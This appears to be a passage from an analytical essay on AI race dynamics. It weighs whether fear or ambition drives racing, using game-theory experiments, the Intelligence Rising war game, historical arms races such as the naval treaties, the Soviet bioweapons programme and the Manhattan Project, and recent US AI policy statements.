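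In four prisoner's dilemmas that participants played only once, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, found that the payoffs linked to fear and to greed each helped to predict behaviour. Participants were also more likely to cooperate if they had earlier coordinated on the best outcome in a different game, where coordination was in everyone's interest. Successful cooperation on easy problems may therefore help with harder ones. Repeating the dilemma itself is less promising, since Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (1999) found that cooperation in repeated games was low and fell further with repetition, though it was higher when cooperators had more to gain.

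Fear may reduce cooperation more than greed does. Mantilla (2012), in *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, compared three games and found that fear had a considerably larger effect, even when the same two people kept playing each other. If leaders respond in the same way, reassuring a rival would achieve more than shrinking the prize by a similar amount. But anyone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives up money, and these experiments measure how much fear and greed reduce people's willingness to do that. A government that cared only about its own payoffs would have no such willingness to begin with.

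Fear is also hard to isolate in an experiment. Simpson had earlier tested the hypothesis that men defect out of greed and women out of fear, and found support only for the part about greed. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* argues that Simpson's fear-only game contained no real fear, because players who know that neither can profit by exploiting the other have no obvious reason to worry. The paper proposes an asymmetric game that restores the risk of exploitation, and the results from that game supported the part about fear.

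### Striking first with nothing to gain

That argument resembles Schweller's claim that states seeking only security would have no reason to fight one another. A Japanese experiment suggests that people may attack anyway. In the game used in *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), neither player could make money by attacking, but a significant proportion of participants still attacked.

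A follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), describes how the original game worked. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen, and either could press a button within 60 seconds. Pressing it cost 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other player's button. If neither pressed, both kept their full 1,500 yen. Almost half of the participants pressed the button, nearly all of them within the first second. In another version, only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear from the other. Only one of 26 participants pressed it.

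In the terms used for the race models, everyone in this game was a status-quo player and everyone knew it. In the one-button version, where the rival was certain to hold back, almost all of them held back too. When both buttons worked, fear was enough to make many of them attack, as one would expect from Glaser's reply to Schweller.

In describing the experiment's design, Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* calls restraint the choice that earns the most and says that players had no reasonable expectation of an attack. So many people attacked, however, that fearing an attack was more reasonable than this suggests. Suppose that two players who both press are equally likely to be first. Pressing then gains a player 450 yen on average if the other also presses, and costs 100 yen if the other holds back. Pressing therefore earns more on average when the chance that the other player presses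 is above 100/550, or 18 percent. If half of all players press, those who press earn an average of 1,175 yen and those who hold back earn 1,000.

The follow-up study tested 176 students at Hokkaido University with smaller sums. This made an attack less damaging, so a player could tolerate more suspicion.

| Version | Each player starts with | Victim loses | Pressing pays if the chance of attack is above | Share who pressed |
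|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| Follow-up | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the follow-up, restraint was the more profitable choice, and most people chose it. The trust threshold predicts a change in this direction. But two experiments are too few to confirm the theory, and the original researchers found attack rates of only about 30 percent when they divided participants into groups for the standard game.

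The groups in the follow-up were deliberately trivial, based on whether participants preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Participants attacked members of their own group and the other group equally often. Men pressed the button at a rate of 30 percent and women at 5 percent. Real rivals have histories and conflicting interests that these groups lacked, so nationality would probably add more fear than group membership did in the experiment.

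### Attackers and defenders

Most experimental games give both players the same motives, but De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, use a game that gives them different ones. An attacker and a defender start with the same amount of money, and each decides how much to spend on the contest without knowing the other's choice. All spending is lost. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they did not spend.

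The attacker can take from the defender, but the defender can't take anything from the attacker, so the attacker's motive is ambition and the defender's is fear. Both have the same amount at stake, since the attacker takes exactly what the defender gives up. Researchers can therefore compare the two motives more directly than in a prisoner's dilemma.

De Dreu and Gross combined three experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders, who each made 30 to 60 decisions and met a new opponent every time. Attackers spent less than defenders on average because they more often spent nothing. When they fought, they spent about as much as defenders. Defenders survived 66 percent of the contests.

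A low success rate does not by itself show that attackers lack motivation, because the rules favour the defender, who wins ties. De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Political games of attack and defence* that attackers would win only about 30 percent of contests even if everyone played perfectly. In theory, a player with 10 units should never spend more than 6, and attackers should abstain more than a third of the time. Actual players on both sides often spent more than 6, and the contests destroyed about 40 percent of their combined wealth.

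Contests between teams provide better evidence that fear is the stronger motive. In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues had 276 participants play in teams of three. Each member received 20 units and chose how much to contribute to the team's attack or defence. Perfect players would have contributed slightly more to attack than to defence, but the participants contributed more to defence.

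| | Attackers, in theory | Attackers, observed | Defenders, in theory | Defenders, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 10.2 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Contests won | 32% | 22.5% | 68% | 77.5% |

Attacking teams also had more trouble coordinating. When members could fine one another, they contributed more to the attack but won no more often. When members chose in turn, so that later ones could follow the first, attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent, while defenders' contributions hardly changed. A revisionist government or company with a clear chain of command might therefore avoid this coordination problem.

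In a version of the experiment where 35 pairs stayed together for 40 rounds, De Dreu and Gross found that attackers spent more when the defender had recently spent little, and those who did this most consistently earned the most. Defenders spent more after heavy attacks. Visible readiness to respond therefore discouraged attackers somewhat, as it does a moderate revisionist that has to move first. The same pattern gives an attacker a reason to appear peaceful until the defender relaxes.

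De Dreu and Gross find a similar imbalance between states. Of almost 1,500 militarised disputes in which only one side was revisionist, only 25 percent ended in the revisionist's favour. This advantage for defenders is weak reassurance about AI. A defender in the laboratory contest keeps the status quo by matching the attacker's effort, but in a race for a decisive technology, matching that effort gives the defender only an even chance of winning and adds to the pressure on safety. In the laboratory, a failed attack also does little lasting harm, and a successful one takes a few coins before the next round begins, whereas a one-in-four chance of success would be alarming if a single success were permanent.

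### An AI race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had pairs of participants play a game presented as a technology race. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they added to the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

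Both of the experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. Participants behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and many chose unsafe development even at 90 percent. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

The experimenters then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more later. The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice.

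The experimenters attribute their results to fear of falling behind, but ambition could explain them equally well. Neither player could call off the race, so a trailing player had the same reason to speed up whether they hated to lose or badly wanted to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. To separate the two motives, an experiment would have to let both players stop and keep what they had. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in most AI race models a disaster harms everyone.

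To explain the role of early choices, the experimenters built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At low risk, players who are always unsafe do best. At intermediate risk, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then respond to the rival's last move, and at high risk it is to start safe and then do the same. However, the model fits the data best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread, which suggests that much of the participants' behaviour was noise.

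### Playing governments and companies

War games are more realistic than laboratory experiments but much less controlled. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing the United States and China and two representing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

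Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had as many as 60. The groups came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and all but four sessions included some players with expert knowledge. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America.

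"In quite a few games," the side that was behind, usually working with its national companies, attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI. Many of these attacks were cyber operations, but some were military, and in a few sessions players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that the attackers mainly wanted to stop a rival from making its dominance and values permanent. On this account, the typical laggard acted out of fear, and its attack resembled a preventive strike.

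The players' actions do not always fit that account. In one typical operation, China and a Chinese company tried both to halt an American project and to position themselves to steal the technology. In about a third of the most recent sessions, the Chinese side seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly because they were important for computing power. The seizures set American companies back, and the Chinese side sometimes restarted production for its own use. A laggard that hoped to win would have attacked in the same circumstances as one that only feared losing, because a successful attack could remove the leader and leave the attacker's own project intact.

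Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and players often broke them. In some sessions the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one party with large research resources was not. Teams representing companies spoke often about safety, but no team in any of the 43 sessions delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every session. When players did pause development, they did so before reaching that level, and those sessions tended to end better.

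After four years of running the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees every state's autonomy, whoever wins. They even became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such a guarantee. In the race models, the guarantee lowers L. It would reassure a laggard that attacks out of fear, but would give an ambitious one less than it wants. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Russia would be hard to satisfy with such an agreement because it is trying to annex other states.

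Some of the players' ambition also came from the rules of the game. Each team had formal victory conditions, and states could win by accumulating military, cyber or diplomatic power, so players who wanted only to preserve the status quo were ignoring part of their instructions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. Players who know that a session is about to end also have less to lose by breaking a promise, which may explain why so much of the conflict came in the last turns.

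The evidence about these sessions comes from the people who designed and ran them. Three facilitators compared their recollections, using written records for 17 of the 43 sessions, and each knew the others' views. During play, they decided which attacks succeeded and narrated the consequences, so they may have encouraged the patterns they later noticed. Their observation that teams playing the Chinese side took safety at least as seriously as those playing the American side mostly reflects how Western players imagine China.

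### From participants to leaders

In these experiments, small sums of money stand in for survival, territory or power. The best result in the second round of Yoder and Haynes's game was worth a dollar. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* ran the attacker–defender contest with participants in 51 countries, which reduces the dependence on Western students, but each had only ten minutes' average wages at stake. Larger sums might make people more careful, but they might also make frightened players more frightened. Experiments with small stakes cannot show which effect would be stronger.

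Yoder and Haynes argue that students are a reasonable test of whether a mechanism works. If foreign policy officials are more experienced and more rational than undergraduates, they should follow Kydd's model more closely. On that view, the finding that intermediate stakes work best probably applies to officials too, though officials may fail less often than the students did. But officials also answer to voters, parties and armed forces, and they may have been chosen partly for their suspicion of foreign rivals. Either could make them harder to reassure than students who stood to lose only a dollar.

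Assigning motives creates a different problem, because an experimenter can pay someone to be a revisionist but can't make that person want to dominate others. According to De Dreu and colleagues, people who care about others' welfare spend less on attack but no less on defence, so some of the restraint that attackers show in the laboratory may come from reluctance to take a stranger's money. Leaders may be less reluctant. De Dreu and colleagues expect repeated political contests to favour people who care little for others, are too optimistic about winning and want victory more than profit. Laboratory attackers would then be a poor guide to such people, and a worse one than laboratory defenders are to leaders who are simply afraid.

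None of these experiments tests the main reason a revisionist might hold back in the race models, which is that racing alone is a bad bet when the danger to everyone, itself included, is large enough. Experimenters cannot threaten participants with a disaster a hundred times worse than losing a dollar. In Intelligence Rising, unsafe AI could ruin the outcome for every team, and no team waited at the end, but the players knew they were in no real danger.

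## What past arms races show

Researchers have to infer what governments in past arms races wanted. Statistical studies use alliances, military spending and other records that exist for hundreds of states. Historians can also draw on what leaders told each other in private, though only for a few races at a time.

### Measures of dissatisfaction

Much of the statistical work tests power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958. According to the theory, a major war is most likely when a rising state dissatisfied with the international order catches up with the leading state. As Greve and Levy explain in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* (2018), the theory's followers broadly agree that a challenger reaches parity at 80 percent of the leader's power. They agree much less about how to measure dissatisfaction.

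The most common measure of a state's satisfaction with the status quo compares its alliances with those of the leading power, assuming that states with similar allies have similar interests. But states whose interests closely align may not need a formal alliance, and satisfied states also tighten their alliances when they feel threatened. Alliances also differ in what they promise. According to *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026), only about 35 percent include a pledge of defence, 16 percent include a pledge of neutrality, and just over 10 percent are offensive pacts. *Choice or Circumstance?* adds that the standard similarity score ignores how rare alliances are, so two states can look similar mainly because neither has many allies.

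A second measure, from the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, seems more direct. The dataset covers cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and its coders record which side wanted to change the status quo. However, Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Participant (MIP) Codebook*, left these codings out of their version of the data because their initial reviews suggested that the codings were unreliable and often uninformative. They are instead recording what each side wanted on each issue and how the status quo changed. The problem with the codings probably also affects De Dreu and Gross's finding that revisionists seldom got their way in one-sided disputes. Even a reliable coding would show only that a state wanted something changed, which may be true whether it sought a buffer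 zone or an empire.

Gibler and Kang, in *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, propose a third measure of satisfaction, the interest that governments pay to borrow. They argue that a state that struggles to finance its development has less reason to like the existing order. Greve and Levy object that lenders also charge more when they expect a war, and satisfied states can face wars too. Some governments also avoid foreign loans, and Japan's first finance minister thought such borrowing meant submitting to foreign control.

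Gibler and Kang found little correlation among the leading measures of whether a state is dissatisfied, so a result about "dissatisfied" states may hold only for the measure that produced it.

One problem is that the theory never explained why growth would make some states dissatisfied and others content. Sample (2018) argues in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction* that growing wealth makes a state more satisfied, growing power can make it less satisfied, and a territorial dispute can turn it against a particular neighbour. Data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2001 supported this account. In the race models, greater wealth would raise the value of the status quo and so reduce what a player could gain by overturning it.

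### Build-ups and war

In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Lemke and Werner infer dissatisfaction from unusually large military build-ups. They reason that war requires both opportunity, which parity gives a challenger, and willingness, which the challenger shows by building up more than the leading state. They also apply the theory to regional hierarchies, in which a challenger faces a locally dominant state. Among major powers and a subset of minor ones, war was significantly more likely when the two sides were near parity and when the challenger was building up faster. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy regard Lemke's extension to regional hierarchies as progress for the theory.

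Greve and Levy object to using arms build-ups to measure a state's willingness to overturn the status quo, because a state that is happy with it will often arm when its adversary does. In the race models, fear and ambition can also produce the same effort to win, so a challenger that outbuilds the leader may be acting out of fear.

Other studies test whether arms races lead to war, whatever the motives behind them. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported a very large effect, but his critics found that it came largely from the world wars, which he had split into many separate cases. Paul Diehl could not reproduce the result in 1983. Susan Sample compared several definitions of arms races and disputes in 1997 and concluded that the effect was real but much smaller. The table gives one count from each study.

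| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three counts begin with disputes, so they leave out any arms race that prevented a dispute from starting. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, corrected this by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. The association remained when they modelled the outbreak of disputes and their escalation to war separately, to try to account for hostility that might cause both the race and the war.

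Later work on why races begin weakens the claim that the weapons themselves cause wars. In *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013), Rider finds that races are most likely when rivals dispute territory or when one of them has a new leader. Either condition could also lead to war without a race. The finding about new leaders fits the trust models, since a rival has had little time to learn what a new leader wants. Territory fits both motives, because each side may want the land or fear losing it.

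None of these studies measures motive directly. According to Nioutsikos, researchers use strategic rivalry as a proxy for the motives that turn two build-ups into an arms race, and finding the motives themselves requires detailed research on particular periods. Three cases are especially useful because each involves a state that kept arming, or began to arm, while its main rival was holding back.

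### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. It also stopped most battleship building for ten years and froze fortifications on many Pacific islands. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

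Japan had good reasons to accept the smaller share in 1922. Its navy took up about a third of the government's budget, and American industry could outbuild it many times over. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, reasoned that Japan could not fight the United States without borrowing money and that only the United States could lend it enough. The treaty therefore restrained the stronger country more than the weaker one. In repeated-game terms, Japan held back because it expected to do badly in a mutual race.

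Fear and ambition lead to different predictions about when such a treaty will fail. Suppose there is no risk of a shared disaster, building a fleet costs 8, and Japan expects to win a mutual race only 30 percent of the time. The table shows how much weight Japan must place on the next round to keep the treaty.

| Japan's motives | Racing alone | Mutual race | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
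| Moderate ambition (G = 20, L = 10) | 12 | −9 | 0.57 |
| More fear (G = 20, L = 24.25) | 12 | −19 | 0.39 |
| More ambition (G = 50, L = 10) | 42 | 0 | no weight is enough |

If Japan had grown more afraid of losing, we would expect it to have held on to the treaty more firmly, as long as it trusted the others to comply. It could largely check their compliance because warships are hard to hide. Growing ambition, by contrast, would have led Japan to leave even if its chances of winning and its costs had stayed the same.

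The sequence of events fits growing Japanese ambition better. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 after the League refused to recognise the conquest. In 1934 Japanese negotiators demanded the right to a fleet as large as the American or British one, although the United States had not yet built up to its own treaty limits. Under Cooley and colleagues' classification, Japan by then rejected both the distribution of power and the rules of the international order.

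There is, however, a serious argument that Japan acted out of fear. Many Japanese officers had always believed that they needed at least 70 percent of American strength to defend the western Pacific, so they thought the treaty left Japan in danger even if everyone obeyed it. In March 1934 the American Congress authorised enough ships to reach the treaty limits, which would have reduced Japan's relative strength. Fear could therefore also have given Japan a reason to leave the treaty.

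Historians disagree about what caused Japan's wider expansion. Michael Barnhart emphasises officers who had concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country without its own raw materials would lose a long war. On this view, Japan conquered Manchuria partly for security. Sadao Asada emphasises a struggle within the navy, where opponents of the treaties drove out the officers who had supported them. On Asada's account, Japan's aims changed because different people came to decide them, and no test of Japan's intentions in 1922 could have ruled out such a change.

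Mearsheimer regards Japan's attempt to dominate its region as a reasonable gamble for security. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, calls the same reading of Hitler's policy "preposterous" and doubts that states take such gambles for security. On Rendall's view, great powers behave as if they wanted influence, because states that behave otherwise rarely become or remain great powers. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and survived. A leader who treats second place as a threat to national survival may therefore be overstating L, the loss from defeat, or concealing a wish for rank.

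Rank had mattered to Japan before. Greve and Levy argue that Japan went to war with China in 1894 partly because Chinese control of Korea threatened it and partly to win Western recognition as a great power. Despite several earlier crises, Japan decided on war only after reaching parity with China. Many Japanese later resented the 5:5:3 ratio as a mark of inferior status, and a larger fleet could have satisfied that grievance even without improving anyone's security.

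Japan's exit also turned out much as Katō had feared. Japan gained a temporary advantage by building early, including the world's largest battleships, which it built in secret. But in 1940 the US Congress ordered a fleet that Japan could not match. The threat of a mutual race was real, but it did not deter a government that had come to want more, or that believed the Americans would respond too slowly.

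### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly enlarged its own programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work inside civilian research on drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

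A revisionist state would cheat even if it thought its rival was complying, but a frightened state would not. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks, so the Soviet Union was building weapons its rival had given up. On these facts alone, the Soviet program looks driven by ambition rather than fear.

But Soviet officials may have believed that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme too. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no such programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged the belief by feeding Moscow false reports. If Soviet leaders thought the Americans were at least 65 percent likely to be cheating, even the status-quo player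 in the running example would have cheated in their place. Without inspections, Soviet leaders had little evidence that could have changed their minds.

Fear explains the secrecy less well. Weapons cannot deter an enemy that does not know about them, so a state that mainly wanted protection would have had some reason to let its rival suspect that it could retaliate. The secrecy is not conclusive evidence against fear, though, because admitting to the weapons would have meant admitting to a breach of the treaty. A programme that depended on fear should also have shrunk as relations with the West improved, but this one continued through the late 1980s, while Mikhail Gorbachev was accepting intrusive inspections of Soviet missiles.

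Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the most detailed history of the programme, describe a third influence. Leading Soviet biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. Weapons work brought money and prestige to Soviet biology, which Stalin's government had crippled by suppressing genetics. The scientists, officers and officials who benefited had reasons to keep the programme going whatever the Americans did. They resemble the ruling faction in Powell's model that gains from a war its country would do better to avoid.

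Suspicion of the United States probably helps to explain why the Soviet Union kept its weapons in the early 1970s. The programme's growth over the next 15 years fits better with ambition, or with the interests of those who ran it. Historians cannot settle the question because the most important military files remain closed in Moscow. Inspections of the kind Coe and Vaynman analyse would have been useful in either case, since they could have reassured a frightened government or exposed an ambitious one.

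### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project began out of fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, which worried refugee physicists in the United States and Britain. In 1940 two of those in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a uranium bomb was feasible. They argued that the only effective answer to a German bomb would be the threat to retaliate with another, so the Allies should build one even if they never intended to use it.

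By the end of 1944, American investigators who followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg had found papers showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. A purely fear-based model with Germany as the only rival predicts that the Manhattan Project would then have slowed or stopped, while an ambition-based model predicts that it would have continued, because the United States could now win unopposed.

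The Manhattan Project continued at a faster pace. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that its staff never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender in May 1945. The first test took place on 16 July, the day before President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. He recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, others because they hoped to end the war with Japan, and others because leaving might harm their careers.

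Ambition fits this later period better than fear of Germany does, but only if ambition includes the wish to end a war. In early 1945 the status quo was a bloody war with Japan, and most Americans wanted to end it for reasons unrelated to domination. The United States resembled the declining player described earlier, which values the status quo at less than 0 and so races even against a restrained rival. The bomb was also nearly finished. Once a country has built the factories, the remaining cost of winning the race may be small enough for a modest gain to justify it.

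Fear of a German bomb persuaded scientists to start work on the Manhattan Project, but some of the people in charge had other aims from early on. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over in 1942 he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy. In May 1943 the project's supervising committee discussed possible targets and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

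Historians still argue about how much the Soviet Union influenced the American decision to use the bomb in 1945. Gar Alperovitz holds that American leaders used it largely to impress Stalin. Barton Bernstein and many others think the main purpose was to end the war quickly, and that influence over the Soviet Union was a welcome but secondary benefit. In both accounts the United States hoped to gain something, and neither depends on any remaining fear of Germany. Fear of the Soviet Union may also have played a part, although Groves expected the Soviets to need as long as 20 years to build their own bomb.

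A race can continue after the fear that started it has gone. A credible guarantee in 1940 that Germany would not build an atomic bomb might have kept the Allied project small. The same guarantee had no such effect in 1945 because the project had by then acquired money, factories and new uses. A policymaker who learns why a rival entered a race still has to ask whether the rival is staying in it for the same reason.

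In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but Hans Bethe soon found errors in his calculation. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton in 1959, Compton had been prepared to stop the project if the chance of such a disaster was above about three in a million. That limit would make sense against a restrained rival only for someone who thought the disaster more than 300,000 times as bad as victory was good. The status-quo player's ratio is 100. Bethe later said there had never been a real chance of igniting the atmosphere, and a technical report completed after the war reached much the same conclusion.

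Before the test, the scientists calculated the risk of a large shared danger and found it negligible. The race therefore does not show whether the United States would have stopped in the face of such a danger. The scientists accepted smaller risks more readily. They prepared to evacuate nearby areas in case of heavy fallout, but did not warn the people who lived there.

### How these weapons differ from AI

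Advanced AI combines features that were separate in the three cases.

| Technology | Can rivals watch it develop? | Civilian use | Decisive advantage | Danger to the builder's own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Mostly | Little | No | Negligible |
| Biological weapons | Hardly | Large, for the same research | No | Local accidents, possible epidemics |
| Atomic bombs, 1939–1945 | Hardly | Little at the time | Brief and incomplete | Local fallout |
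| Advanced AI | Data centres, but not what runs in them | Very large | Disputed | Possibly catastrophic |

The last column matters most for the models. In the two-player game, a player of any type would gain from being the only one to race if there were no risk of a shared disaster and building cost nothing. The cost of a naval race restrained Japan in the 1920s, but such a race could not destroy the winner. None of the cases can show whether a 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe would restrain a revisionist government, or whether such a government would believe the estimate. Working faster could not change whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but it may make an AI system less safe.

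The years after 1945 offer some evidence about how countries act when they have a decisive advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, and did not use them to stop the Soviet program. It may not have wanted domination enough to fight for it. It also had few bombs at first, and a war against the Soviet army would have been long, with heavy losses. The owner of an AI that could disable a rival faster and with fewer losses would have less reason for restraint.

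Governments ran all three weapons programmes, but private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public. An unusual build-up in AI is therefore even weaker evidence of political aims than it was for Lemke and Werner's challengers. A country's spending on chips and data centres may rise because its government wants supremacy or fears a rival, but it will also rise if customers want more AI.

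## What today's competitors say and do

The private deliberations of today's AI competitors are even harder to study than the closed Soviet military files. Researchers have to use speeches, official plans, export rules and signed agreements to judge whether the United States, China and the leading companies are racing out of fear or ambition.

### How to tell fear from ambition

A statement or act reveals a player's motive only if one type of player is much more likely to make it than the other. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be a revisionist or a status-quo player. If 90 percent of revisionists and 60 percent of status-quo players would declare that they must win the AI race, hearing the declaration should raise the observer's estimate that the government is revisionist only from 50 to 60 percent. If 50 percent of revisionists but only 5 percent of status-quo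 players would speed up after a rival had verifiably stopped, seeing the government do so should raise that estimate from 50 to 91 percent.

Observers can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. An observer who heard the same leader make the declaration three times, and treated each as new evidence, would reach a suspicion of 77 percent. The status-quo player in the running example can tolerate only 65 percent, so this mistake alone could lead it to race.

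| Statement or act | Frightened player | Ambitious player |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it must not fall behind | Likely | Likely |
| Restricts a rival's access to chips | Likely | Likely |
| Proposes common rules while behind | Likely | Likely, to slow the leader |
| Seeks a lead that nobody can ever close | Possible, as insurance | Likely |
| Refuses a ban that it expects everyone to obey | Only if it sees little danger and expects to win | Likely |
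| Speeds up after a rival has verifiably stopped | Unlikely | Likely |

Even the leading power is a revisionist if it wants permanent dominance rather than roughly the advantage it has now. A country can also want permanent dominance out of fear, because a permanent lead protects it from whoever governs its rival in ten years.

A leader's response to a reliable ban would reveal more. Even if the technology were perfectly safe, the status-quo player would prefer a race to such a ban only if its chance of winning were above L/(G + L), or 91 percent. The threshold would be 33 percent for the moderate revisionist and 17 percent for the strong revisionist. Once the status-quo player puts the risk of disaster at 1 percent, it prefers the ban even if it is certain to win. Washington and Beijing have so far discussed steps much smaller than a ban.

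### The United States

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which begins by describing a race for global dominance in AI. In an opening statement, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. This goal goes well beyond keeping the present lead, but offensive realists would expect a frightened state to adopt it too. Many of the plan's measures, such as lighter regulation, faster data centre construction and exports of American AI to allies, would also suit a government that mainly wanted economic growth.

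The US government wanted a larger lead before this administration took office. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Biden administration restricted China's access to those chips.

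Wanting a general lead in technology is different from racing to build superintelligence. In December 2024 *The Manhattan Trap* described the general lead as the dominant aim in American politics, although a congressional commission had just recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Trump has since blurred the difference. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and rejected global control of the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He uses the term for AI in general, so the slogan does not show that he wants a system far beyond human ability.

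Trump had used almost the same words nine days earlier in Ireland. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he said the United States was leading China and he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted to stay ahead, but his reason was defensive. He said losing the American edge would threaten national security.

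Trump's beliefs about the race make his motive harder to infer. He thinks the United States has a large lead and that the predicted disasters won't happen. A status-quo player who was almost certain of both would also refuse to be bound by global rules.

The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 AI chips to China under licence. A government in an all-out race would not do this, whether it wanted to dominate China or was terrified of a Chinese victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, treats the repeated loosening of export controls as evidence that the United States has not consistently been racing. Commercial interests most likely explain the loosening, and they imply that at least part of the government does not expect the race to end in one decisive victory.

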